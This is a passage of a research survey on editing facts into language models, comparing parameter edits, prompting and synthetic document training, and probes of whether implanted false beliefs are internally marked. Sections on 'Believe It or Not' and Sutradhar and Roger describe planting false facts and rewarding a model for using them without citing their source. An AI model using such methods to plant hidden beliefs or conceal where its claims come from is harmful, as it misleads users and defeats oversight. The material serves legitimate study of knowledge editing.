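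When the edit is made at a deeper layer, two-hop accuracy falls if the edited fact is the first hop and rises if it is the second. The rise looks small because deep edits often fail even when the prompt is simply reworded. In later layers, the key computed at the subject depends more on the surrounding words, so the average cosine similarity between the keys from the original and reworded prompts falls from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. Dividing the two-hop score by the score for the fact alone removes most of this effect. For second-hop edits, this ratio rises from 5% at layer 5 to 36% at layer 20.

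The layer account doesn't explain everything. After a first-hop edit at layer 5, GPT-J usually got both facts right separately, yet it answered only 28.3% of the two-hop questions correctly. Part of the problem is that it stopped at the first answer, like answering "Hartford" when asked for the river. When He and colleagues barred the first-hop answer from the output, the edited model's correct final answers rose from 85 to 121, while the unedited model's rose only from 121 to 125. These counts don't match the accuracies in the table, so the scoring was presumably different. ROME computes its value to make "Hartford" the next word, so the edit may well make "Hartford" more likely even when the question asks for something else.

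Nor does the edit erase the old answer. In 46% of cases, it was still among the edited model's ten most likely next tokens.

### Editing the later layers too

An obvious remedy is to put the edit in more layers. With copies in six layers, ROME's score for second-hop edits rose from 3.9% to 39.8%, but its score for first-hop edits fell from 28.3% to 23.3%.

Locality fell from 76.3% to 17.0% and the fluency score fell by more than half, although He and colleagues conclude that their approach maintains language quality. The loss of locality also casts doubt on the improvement. The new object is the right answer to a second-hop question, so a model that says "Hartford" far too readily will often be correct. That habit doesn't help on first-hop questions, and the extra copies didn't improve results on those.

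IFMET, a method from Zhang, Li and colleagues, first makes an ordinary edit in early layers, then edits deeper layers using a two-hop prompt, such as one that asks for the capital of the country where Barcelona is located. When the edited fact came late in the reasoning chain, direct-answer accuracy rose from 6.5% with PMET to 33.4% with IFMET, and the share of responses giving the old answer fell from 41.9% to 24.3%.

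IFMET needed both the deeper layers and the two-hop prompts to improve much on PMET. On a smaller set of questions, PMET scored 15.9% and IFMET 28.4%. Editing early layers with two-hop prompts scored 15.1%, and editing deeper layers with the original one-hop prompt scored 17.7%. This further supports the layer account, because the later lookup at the end of a question uses a different key from the one at the word "Spain".

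But Zhang, Li and colleagues built the two-hop prompts from MQuAKE's own facts, so some may have closely resembled the test questions. A stricter test would make the edit with a prompt about Barcelona and then ask about Picasso. If the model gave the new capital only when a question followed a chain of facts used in the edit, the method would have added answers without making the fact generally available.

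### When written reasoning misses the edit

The layer account may explain why writing out the steps helps. Once the model has written "Spain", the edited early layers can process the name as part of the text. Yet for PMET's late edits, written reasoning raised accuracy only from 6.5% to 11.9%.

One reason is that the model's written steps may never involve the edited fact. *PokeMQA* (2023) introduced a stricter score, hop-wise accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if every intermediate step is also the expected one. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues applied this score to Llama 3 8B with written reasoning, ROME's result fell from 15.3% to 6.5%, and MEMIT's from 18.0% to 7.2%. More than half of the correct answers therefore included at least one step that was not the expected one.

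Liu, Zhu and colleagues use the term "edit skipping" for cases where a model works through a question without using the relevant edit. They describe it mainly in systems that leave the weights alone and keep a list of edits outside the model. One such system is MeLLo, proposed in the MQuAKE paper. It has the model split a question into smaller ones, answer each, and check the answers against the list. Suppose the list contains a new US president and the question is where the First Lady was born. If the model's first small question is "Who is the First Lady?", it can answer from memory without looking up the president. With GPT-4o mini, MeLLo answered 33.2% of questions correctly, but only 8.2% both correctly and with the expected steps.

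Searching for relevant edits before splitting the question reduces the problem. On Llama 3 8B, a method that does this reached 65.3% final accuracy and 46.3% hop-wise accuracy, compared with 36.6% and 11.3% for MeLLo.

Some skipped edits are hard to blame on the model's reasoning. In another example, the edit moves Los Angeles to Asia, and the model first identifies the state the city is in. It can then get from California to the United States to North America using only unedited facts. A person might reason the same way, although they should notice the conflict with what they had been told. Hop-wise accuracy also penalises a sound alternative route to the right answer, so it probably understates what some of these models can do.

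### Reasoning models that reject the edit

Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested edits on Vision-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that answers questions about pictures. One edit was meant to make the model identify a photograph of the Central Library at UNAM, a university in Mexico City, as Brasenose College, Oxford.

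The edits looked almost perfect under teacher forcing, which bypasses the model's written reasoning. When Huang, Wang and colleagues let the model write freely and had a second model check whether its reasoning relied on the edited fact, scores fell by 5.5 to 99 percentage points, depending on the method and on whether the picture contradicted the edit.

They describe three kinds of failure:

- Fine-tuning, LoRA (a cheaper form of fine-tuning) and WISE destroyed the format of the model's reasoning in every output.
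- When the new fact was in the prompt, the model often noted that the picture contradicted it and sided with the picture. The score was 57.2% for compatible pictures and 10.8% for contradictory ones.
- GRACE, which stores edits in an external table, succeeded on 91.2% of the original questions and 0.2% of reworded ones. This result comes from Qwen2.5-VL, which doesn't write out its reasoning by default.

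The second kind isn't obviously a failure. Someone who recognises the library and is told that it is an Oxford college ought to object. The CRANE method trains a model to accept the supplied fact even when the picture contradicts it, which makes edits more effective but has little to do with whether the model knows anything.

CRANE's multi-hop results also show that a model can use an edited fact in its reasoning and still get the final answer wrong. With contradictory pictures, the trained model used the edited identity as an intermediate step in 96.9% of questions but reached the right final answer in only 40.8%. The model may have lacked the next fact in many of the chains. Huang, Wang and colleagues don't report a test of those facts alone, and they didn't try ROME or MEMIT on these models.

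### Does a fact count as usable if it has to be spelled out?

A model should count as reasoning with an edited fact if it writes out the steps itself. If it writes "Picasso was a citizen of Spain", then "the capital of Spain is Hartford", and then answers "Hartford", it has recalled the edited fact and used it. People also work through difficult questions on paper, and nobody takes that as a sign that they don't know the facts they write down. Mrs. T could not have connected her sentence about McKinley to his death, however much she wrote down.

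By this standard, MEND's edits of real changes did fairly well on GPT-J, scoring 38.2% against 46.8% for the unedited model. ROME's false edits scored 19.9% against 39.5%, so they were about half as usable as ordinary facts. An edit also falls short if the model can use it only when it writes out its steps. Such a model is closer to someone who has memorised a correction than to someone who has absorbed it, because without those steps it still gives answers that assume Madrid.

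When the edited fact is supplied from outside, the model only needs to read it. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) gives a model the edited facts, sometimes mixed with irrelevant ones, and trains it to reason with them explicitly. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 90.2% on MQuAKE questions this way. This shows that small models can chain new facts they are given, though it isn't evidence that the model knew them.

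GPT-J provides a closer comparison. When MeLLo supplied the edits from its list, GPT-J answered 38.9% of the questions on which ROME and MEMIT had done badly, while the unedited model had answered 39.5% using the old facts. The comparison isn't exact, because MeLLo's prompts also guide the model through the steps. Still, GPT-J could evidently reason with false facts about as well as with ordinary ones when it didn't have to retrieve them from edited weights.

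## Does a fact behave better when it is taught through documents?

GPT-J reasoned better with new facts when they were in its prompt than when they were edited into its weights, but only a change to the weights lasts. Training a model on documents about a fact might make the fact both lasting and usable. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, editing and document training on the same facts, usually inserting one fact at a time into the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

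They used 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility. The training cutoff in the table is the date the model's training data ends.

| Grade | Facts | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four | Specialist knowledge |
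| Before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022 | Reports of one event |
| After the training cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing in the training data |

Each fact comes with a story of several paragraphs that gives background, evidence and implications. This partly answers the objection that an edit often leaves open several reasonable ways to revise other facts. If the new fact is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for instance, the story can specify whether the year is still the same length.

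For the prompting method, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For the parameter edit, they split the story into single-sentence claims and applied AlphaEdit to them. For document training, they used 40,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

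The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method needs a short subject and a short object. "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and adding the missing context makes the key less specific to the subject. Slocum and colleagues tried more rewordings of each claim, but this did not consistently improve results. AlphaEdit's results below partly reflect how poorly stories fit its format.

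### Using the fact when nobody asks about it

The first measure tests whether a model uses the fact in work that only indirectly depends on it. For the cake fact, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from guessed quantities) of bakeries' maintenance budgets. Those budgets depend on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false story or the truth, and the researchers left out unclear answers.

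Prompting and document training both did well on this measure, but less well for egregious facts in practical tasks such as coding. AlphaEdit mostly failed. One subtle fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios. When a user asked whether a finance degree should require courses in psychology and neuroscience, the prompted and document-trained models both recommended the courses and cited the invented research. The AlphaEdit model weighed the options without mentioning the research.

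However, the document-trained model may not have inferred anything. Some of the 40,000 documents about hot ovens could easily have discussed repairs, and then the model only had to remember what they said. This possibility makes the scores weaker evidence of reasoning than they look. The fact could still be like ordinary knowledge, since ordinary facts also appear in training alongside their consequences.

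The scoring also favours a model that brings up its inserted fact whenever it can. On questions about consequences, the judge must count an answer that doesn't mention the false story as siding with the truth. Document training makes models mention the fact too often. One model, trained on false claims about the ALS drug Relyvrio, brought up the drug when a user asked how regulators assess treatments for rare neurological diseases. Mixing in web pages and starting each training document with a marker reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

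### When someone challenges the fact

The second measure is whether the model keeps to the fact when challenged. In one test, a system prompt states that the model has just learned something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, the model has to find the errors in a text that assumes the fact. The hardest test is a four-turn debate against Claude Sonnet 4, which argues that the fact is false.

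Slocum and colleagues found that the warning about false training only slightly lowered belief in document-trained facts, and most of those facts also survived the other two tests. The egregiously false ones were much more fragile, and prompted facts did badly. For example, Kansas voters actually rejected the abortion amendment, with 59% against. In sample answers to the warning prompt, the prompted and edited models said it was defeated, but the document-trained model still said it had passed by 52% to 48%.

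Prompted facts pass the first measure and fail the second because a prompt doesn't change the weights, which still hold the true result from pretraining. A budget estimate doesn't require the model to choose between the two versions, so its answer follows the prompt. When the researchers ask the model what it really believes, it has to choose, and it usually gives the version in the weights.

A control experiment supports this explanation and suggests that the document-trained model isn't just pretending that the false story is true. Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend the story was true. This model gave the false answer to plain questions but often dropped it when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. When a false answer would cause real harm, it also dropped subtle facts and false pre-cutoff events far more often than the document-trained model did.

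Longer reasoning didn't undo the inserted facts either. The researchers inserted six of them into Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. None of the methods for extending its reasoning consistently lowered its belief in the facts, and it changed its position partway through at most 10% of the time. In one case it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

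Persistence isn't always desirable, though. In the published debate about Kansas, the opponent argues that such a narrow win could not have changed the law so quickly but never gives the real result, so a well-informed person could reasonably keep their position. But document-trained models also kept their false facts when the researchers pointed out other facts about the world that contradicted the false ones, often replying that the matter required "a nuanced understanding".

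Belief in the inserted facts did fall substantially when a simulated web search returned authoritative evidence for the true account. But when the search gave an unedited model the false account instead, the model abandoned the true one about as readily for most kinds of fact.

Models were less consistent with egregiously false facts. The model taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether the model appeared to believe the law depended on the question, as with the edited models that gave two different capitals for Spain.

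### What probes find inside the model

A model might represent a statement as false while behaving as if it were true. The third measure checks for this using probes, simple classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input.

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about ordinary matters, such as whether something is a company or an artist, and then applied it to the inserted facts. They counted an insertion as successful only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Facts inserted through document training or prompting usually met this standard, except for the egregious ones.

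But the model abandoned many of those prompted facts as soon as someone challenged them, so passing this probe can't be strong evidence of lasting belief. The probe may detect what the model is treating as true in the current conversation.

The researchers also ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted 20 false facts and 20 true ones into a single model by document training, and added 20 facts that they had not inserted. For each of the 60 facts, they trained a probe on statements about the other 59 and tested it on that one. This time the probes identified most of the false facts as false, but they missed all the false events after the training cutoff and three of the five before it.

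A two-number example shows how both probe results can be correct. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) for every true statement, (−1, 0) for an ordinary falsehood and (1, 1) for an inserted falsehood. A probe trained only on ordinary statements can use just the first number, which is the same for true statements and inserted falsehoods, so it classifies the inserted falsehood as true. A probe also trained on inserted falsehoods can use the second number to separate them from true statements. If it subtracts twice the second number from the first, true statements score 1 and both kinds of falsehood score −1.

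It is harder to say what the mark consists of. Slocum and colleagues examined it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into more interpretable features. Some of the features the probe relied on respond to conspiracy theories and other false claims, which suggests that the model still detects something wrong with the inserted facts. Others respond to hypothetical scenarios, or to whether something is normal or surprising.

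The last kind may come from the writing style of the documents, which use words like "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text. The 20 inserted true facts help control for this, because they came from the same kind of generated documents. But documents about less plausible claims may express more surprise, and the probe could be picking up that difference. Either explanation would account for the probe missing the most plausible falsehoods. The probes show that most inserted falsehoods remain distinguishable from truths, but they don't show that the model disbelieves them.

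### Training a model to accept any fact in its prompt

Document training needs a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one model to adopt any statement placed inside a tag in its system prompt. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in the tag before each document. They then put a false fact absent from training in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

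The belief rate counts an answer only if the model acts on the fact without naming the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions about unseen facts, the original model scored 0.09. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86, a gain of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase after the first 100. An appendix gives lower rates for answers that don't cite the prompt, about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000, so the figures above may include some answers that did cite it.

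On Fermi estimates and questions about consequences, the model did nearly as well as models trained separately on each fact, except for events after the training cutoff. It was weaker under push-back, a test in which the user first asks whether the model is sure, then claims to have checked authoritative sources that state the opposite. The model passes only if it still asserts the fact after both challenges. Models trained on a single fact had seen 10,000 documents about it, which may have given them more supporting detail than one sentence in a tag does.

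The results were less encouraging for a larger model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. After similar training, it acted on the fact in about 90% of answers, but mostly by openly following the tag. It acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt in at most 20% of answers.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the 8-billion-parameter model for using the fact without naming its source. Its belief rate rose, and on some tests it matched the rate from separate document training. But the reward was almost the same as the belief rate, and they warn that training on a measure makes that measure harder to trust. The model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before.

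They also used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to check whether words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's middle layers. These words appeared clearly when the original model processed a tagged falsehood. In the trained models, they appeared about as rarely for tagged falsehoods as for true facts. This evidence is somewhat independent of the reward, which graded only the model's written output. Still, a model could fail to register a statement as false without believing it.

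### Real findings, taught without varied documents

Variety in the documents seems to make a fact usable beyond direct questions. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. The least varied set contained only paraphrases of the story. Answers to direct questions hardly depended on variety, but performance on the indirect tasks improved a lot as variety increased.

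*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between recall and use with true facts. Its benchmark uses comparisons between cancer treatments from published clinical studies. A typical fact is that one drug combination works less well than another for colon cancer after surgery. The main experiment fed 283 findings from 2025 onwards, in 48 weekly batches, into five models with 4 or 8 billion parameters.

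Each finding has questions at five levels:

- Recall: the comparison, as the model originally learned it.
- Rewording: the same comparison in other words.
- Reversal: the same comparison with the treatments in the opposite order.
- Open comparison: a free-form answer about how the two treatments compare.
- Use: a treatment recommendation, in response to a question that doesn't ask for the comparison.

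Thede and colleagues tested twelve update methods. Two edit the model's parameters (MEMIT and AlphaEdit), and four add a memory, extra weights or worked examples to the model (WISE, GRACE, MEMOIR and IKE). Three train the model further (LoRA-Merge, O-LoRA and SEEKR), and three retrieve documents when a question arrives (BM25, dense and agentic retrieval). The table shows the average change from the original model's scores, in percentage points, for some of these methods.

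| Method | Change in recall | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | −9 | At recall |
| MEMIT | +21 | By open comparison, with large losses |
| GRACE | +46 | At rewording (+0.5) |
| IKE | +51 | At rewording (−0.6) |
| MEMOIR | +60 | At open comparison (−1), after +51 on rewording and +14 on reversal |
| Continued training, average of three methods | +49 | At open comparison (near 0), after +36 on rewording and +19 on reversal |
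| BM25 retrieval | +11 | At rewording (near 0) |

WISE gained 7 points on rewording and lost 1 on reversal. The other two retrieval methods also helped little. No method meaningfully improved open comparisons or recommendations.

The models gained between 20 and 50 points at every level when the prompt included the right evidence, so these failures don't mean the questions were too hard. The failures also can't be due to resistance to false information, because the facts were true. The recommendation scores are less clear-cut because a single trial doesn't always settle which treatment a doctor should recommend. Two clinicians who graded the same answers agreed less on recommendations (a rank correlation of 0.62) than on open comparisons (0.76).

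Answers about earlier findings also got worse as new findings were added. MEMOIR improved answers about the latest findings by 48 points, but the gain was 32 points smaller when Thede and colleagues tested it on older ones.

MedKIT's twelve methods don't include document training, so its results can't show whether varied documents would have led the models to use the findings in their recommendations. Slocum and colleagues' results make this seem likely, but the two sets of results are hard to compare directly because the models in MedKIT were much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama that Slocum and colleagues used.

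### Which properties of a known fact does document training achieve?

A fact taught through documents holds up when questions about it are reworded. Slocum and colleagues translated their questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and belief stayed as high as in English, even though every training document was in English. The fact is evidently not tied to particular words, unlike the toothache edit, which didn't carry over to "tooth pain".

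Plausible facts also affect answers to related questions and persist when the model is challenged. The evidence for reasoning is less complete, because a Fermi estimate may involve several steps and neither Slocum and colleagues nor Sutradhar and Roger checked each step separately, as the stricter multi-hop tests do. The method works least well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. The probability that the original model gives to the false answer predicts success fairly well, accounting for around 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

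Document training doesn't make a model sensitive to whether a source deserves trust. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened belief only in the egregious facts. When asked directly, the models could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy, but they learned the claims anyway. It made no difference whether the claims were attributed to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody. A person who had read thousands of pages labelled as fake would have no reason to believe them, and most people presumably wouldn't.

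Training on documents can also change more than the intended fact. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. They used 24 real examples, well-known fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and names invented for the test. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell the real from the fictional, while the model trained to accept facts in a tag kept most of it.

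## Do facts learned in ordinary training pass the same tests?

If an edited fact fails a test, that counts against editing only if an ordinary fact in the same model would have passed. In the platypus example an ordinary fact failed too, but that was one fact in one small model. Larger studies have tested unedited models with rewordings, reversals, negations and two-step (multi-hop) questions. Most of these studies didn't also test edited facts, so we have to compare their results with those for edited facts across different models and scoring rules. For multi-hop questions, however, several teams tested the same model before and after an edit.

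### Rewording

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested BERT and similar early models, which fill in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing a text. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "*Seinfeld* originally aired on" and "*Seinfeld* premiered on". The model completed each sentence by choosing from a list of possible answers. For each pair of wordings of the same fact, they counted how often the model gave the same answer to both, whether or not it was right.

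BERT-large gave matching answers for 61.1% of pairs of wordings. The figure was 65.2% for facts that it got right in at least one wording. It got 48.1% of facts right in the standard wording but only 29.5% in every wording.

Scoring by pairs makes the model look less consistent than it was. Suppose a fact has nine wordings, close to the average in this test, and the model gives the right answer to seven of them and the same wrong answer to the other two. Of the 36 possible pairs, 22 match (21 pairs of right answers and one pair of wrong answers), which is 61%. But the generality score used for edits counts single prompts, so it would give this model 78%.

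ROME's edits scored 96% to 99% on mildly reworded prompts under CounterFact's lenient scoring rule. These figures don't suggest that mild rewording affects recall of edited facts more than recall of ordinary ones. When asked directly, models can even recall edited facts better. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Vicuna-7B recalled every fact in a chain far more often after ROME's edits than before, presumably because the edits replaced some facts that it had never learned well.

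The BERT results are mainly of historical interest, since current models are thousands of times larger and probably much more consistent. They also apply only to English. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) found that two multilingual models were about as consistent as BERT in English but considerably less so in other languages. Researchers still need to test the harder rewordings, such as "odontalgia" for "toothache", on ordinary facts as a control.

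### Facts that a model has read in only one order

Both "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" appear on many web pages. An unedited model that can name the capital given the country, and the country given the capital, may have learned the fact separately in each order. To test whether a model can reverse a fact by itself, researchers need facts that appear in its training data in only one order.

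In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) made up such facts about fictitious celebrities. Some facts appeared only with the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…") and others only with the description first. Facts about other celebrities appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that facts can be reversed. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings per order. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these statements, then used new wordings to ask about the facts it had seen in only one order.

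| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps that order (%) | Correct when the question reverses it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

These results are for the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring method, because a description is harder to match word for word than a name. The scoring method does not explain the low reversed scores. Given a description, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set. Smaller models, a Llama model and a much larger dataset gave the same result. However, models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt.

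These facts came from a short extra training run, not from pretraining. But Berglund and colleagues cite a parallel study by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models from scratch on artificial data and also found that the models completely failed to reverse the facts they had learned.

The effect is milder for real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. For the 1,573 child-parent pairs it got right, they then gave it the parent's name and asked for the child. GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough to pass. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when asked about her.

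This is weaker evidence about reversal, because outsiders don't know how often GPT-4's training data stated the relationship in each order. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to discuss private individuals. That training can't be the whole explanation, since Llama models without it were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

Later work has narrowed the claim by showing that the failure depends on how a model learns, not on a general inability of neural networks to store a fact in both directions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A new way of fine-tuning Llama raised its score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards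 and with its word order reversed, keeping names intact, which greatly improved results on reversal tasks. Golovneva and colleagues also say that more data alone doesn't remove the failure, because many facts appear only rarely even in trillions of words.

An edit like ROME's works in one direction, so it should be compared with an ordinary fact that appeared in only one order in the model's training data. Such facts fail the reversal test about as badly as edited ones. Facts that appear in both orders, such as the capitals of countries, do much better. When Niu and colleagues edited capitals and reversed the question, they were therefore comparing a one-way edit with an old fact that the model had probably learned in both directions. The old reversed statement was still in the weights and competed with the new one, which didn't happen with Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. None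 of these studies tested edited and one-order facts in the same model, so it is unclear how much this competition adds to the failure.

### What an unedited model does with "not"

The negation tests on edited models had no control, but a recent study comes close to providing one. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions from six existing test sets and negated them, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city but Madrid is a correct answer. They counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one.

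Two of the six sets consist of factual questions. One draws on RippleEdits, but the models were unedited, so it also tests facts learned in ordinary training. The table shows how often some of the models wrongly repeated their original answer.

| Model | PopQA (%) | RippleEdits (%) | Average over all sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 86.5 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 44.6 | 47.5 | 47.1 |
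| Gemma 3 27B | 31.8 | 55.2 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.7 | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.7 | 49.0 | 39.7 |

Llama's average covers only four sets because the other two require images. Even the two commercial models, both far more capable than any model in the editing experiments, repeated their answers on about half of the RippleEdits questions.

Llama 3.1 8B is closely related to Llama 3 8B, the model that Liu and colleagues edited. After MEMIT's edits, their model gave the edited answer to 69.4% of negated queries on Multi-CounterFact, which lies between the two figures for ordinary facts in the first row. The comparison is inexact because Liu and colleagues used unfinished sentences and Yoon and colleagues used questions. But a rate of about 70% is no sign that an edit has gone wrong. If anything, the 6.2% on Wiki-CounterFact needs explaining, because unedited models usually give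 the same answer to a negated query far more often than that.

Models also repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. An edit may well make its answer more probable than most ordinary answers, so a strict comparison would match edited and ordinary facts for confidence.

Yoon and colleagues then traced what "not" does inside four of the open models. It weakens the attention heads that retrieve the original answer and strengthens heads that carry the kind of answer required, such as a city. Certain MLP neurons favour a particular substitute, often the same one for every question of that kind. When the models failed, these changes still happened but were too weak. In Gemma 3 12B, for example, one head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed.

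The negation had little effect on the information carried by the subject's tokens. It mostly changed how much of that information the later layers used. The same should happen after a ROME edit, because the new fact sits at the subject and "not" can act only later. Edited and ordinary facts seem to depend on the same unreliable step, in which later layers use information from the subject's tokens.

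Training can improve that step without teaching the model any facts. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to shift further from its original answer when a question contained a negation. On PopQA, the share of negated questions where it changed its answer rose from 58.1% to 96.6%, while its accuracy on the plain questions barely changed, from 21.9% to 22.1%. On the other five sets, which weren't used in training, the share rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. If the model held the same facts before and after, its earlier errors came from misunderstanding "not" rather than from missing knowledge.

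This comparison rebuts only one of the criticisms of edited facts. Yoon and colleagues didn't teach their models any negated facts, so there are still no results for ordinary facts to compare with Liu and colleagues' results for negated edits.

### Chaining two facts without writing anything down

Unedited models also struggle to combine two facts unless they write out the steps. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They checked whether the prompt made the model recall Stevie Wonder internally, and whether stronger recall made it use what it knew about his mother. For some types of relation, they found signs of both steps in more than 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was strong only for the first step, and only that step improved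 with model size.

Biran and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) summarises their results as showing that a model often identifies the linking item but its later layers then fail to use it. Edited models also do worst at this second lookup, so part of that weakness predates the editing.

A correct answer to a two-step question doesn't prove that the model combined two facts, because its training data may have stated the answer directly. Balesni and colleagues ruled this out by training four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about invented people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with each fact in 30 wordings. Then they asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 other couples, the training data included the two-step question and its answer, so that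 the models could learn to answer such questions.

All four models recalled the single facts, and most of their answers were right when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

If the layer account of failed edits is right, putting the first fact in earlier layers than the second should help, because the linking item would be ready in time. Balesni and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 8B by training only the lower layers on the first facts and only higher ones on the second, but immediate answers stayed near chance. They point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order anyway. Bad ordering alone would therefore still leave a model about 50% correct, so something else must be going wrong. They guess that a model learns "Hay" as an output when it studies Russ's marriage and as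 an input when it studies Hay's birthplace, and that the two representations are incompatible.

The same model did much better when one of the two facts came from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B the favourite programming languages of invented people, along with 16 other kinds of fact, and asked questions such as who created a given person's favourite language. The model recalled over 99% of the taught facts and about 65% of the pretraining facts. Without writing out intermediate steps, it answered about 20% of the two-step questions. If it had combined the two facts every time it could recall both, it would have answered about 64% (0.99 × 0.65), roughly three times as many.

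The model also got some answers right when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn to chain facts without writing out the steps, but only with a large amount of training data.

In these results, taught facts behave differently from ordinary ones even without parameter editing. The models learned the invented facts through normal training on varied wordings, but still couldn't combine two of them. Balesni and colleagues can't explain why models do so much better when one of the two facts is ordinary, since their guess about mismatched representations seems to apply to that case too.

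### Edited and ordinary facts in the same model

The most direct comparison comes from MQuAKE, where GPT-J did far worse on multi-hop questions after invented facts had been edited in. The gap was even wider for edits that reflected real changes in the world. Without written reasoning, unedited GPT-J answered 34.3% of those questions correctly, judged by the old facts. After editing with ROME or MEMIT, it answered 0.3% correctly, although it could recall every fact in about 98% of the chains.

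Memorisation probably explains some of that gap. Balesni and colleagues cite evidence that it accounts for much, but not all, of models' success on real two-step questions.

A newly taught fact is a fairer standard, because the model can't have memorised its consequences. The fact's position in the chain matters, and edits do reasonably well when the edited fact comes first. In He et al., GPT-J answered 28.3% of two-hop questions correctly after ROME edits to the first-hop fact. In Balesni et al., Llama answered about 20% correctly with taught facts in the same position. The models and questions differ, so the higher score for edits means little. After first-hop edits with PMET, the model even scored higher than it did unedited.

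When the edited fact was the second hop, the model edited with PMET almost always failed, while the unedited model still answered about two in five questions. Memorisation can hardly explain all of that difference, since it should also have helped the unedited model on the first group of questions. But Balesni and colleagues taught only first-hop facts in their mixed experiment, so we don't know whether a fact learned in ordinary training would do any better as the second hop. That comparison is the control most needed for judging these edits.

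The contrast is clearer when models write out their reasoning. The facts Balesni and colleagues taught their models became usable once the models could write out the steps, whereas facts edited into GPT-J with ROME were still only about half as usable as ordinary facts. Balesni and colleagues' models had been trained on examples of written two-step answers, while the edited GPT-J saw such examples only in its prompt, so training on many wordings may explain only part of the difference. Even so, this is the best evidence that edited facts are worse than other newly learned facts, not just worse than old and familiar ones.

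### People don't update perfectly either

Berglund and colleagues note that people also find it harder to recall things like the alphabet backwards. They know of no human case, however, as extreme as a model's complete failure to reverse a fact.

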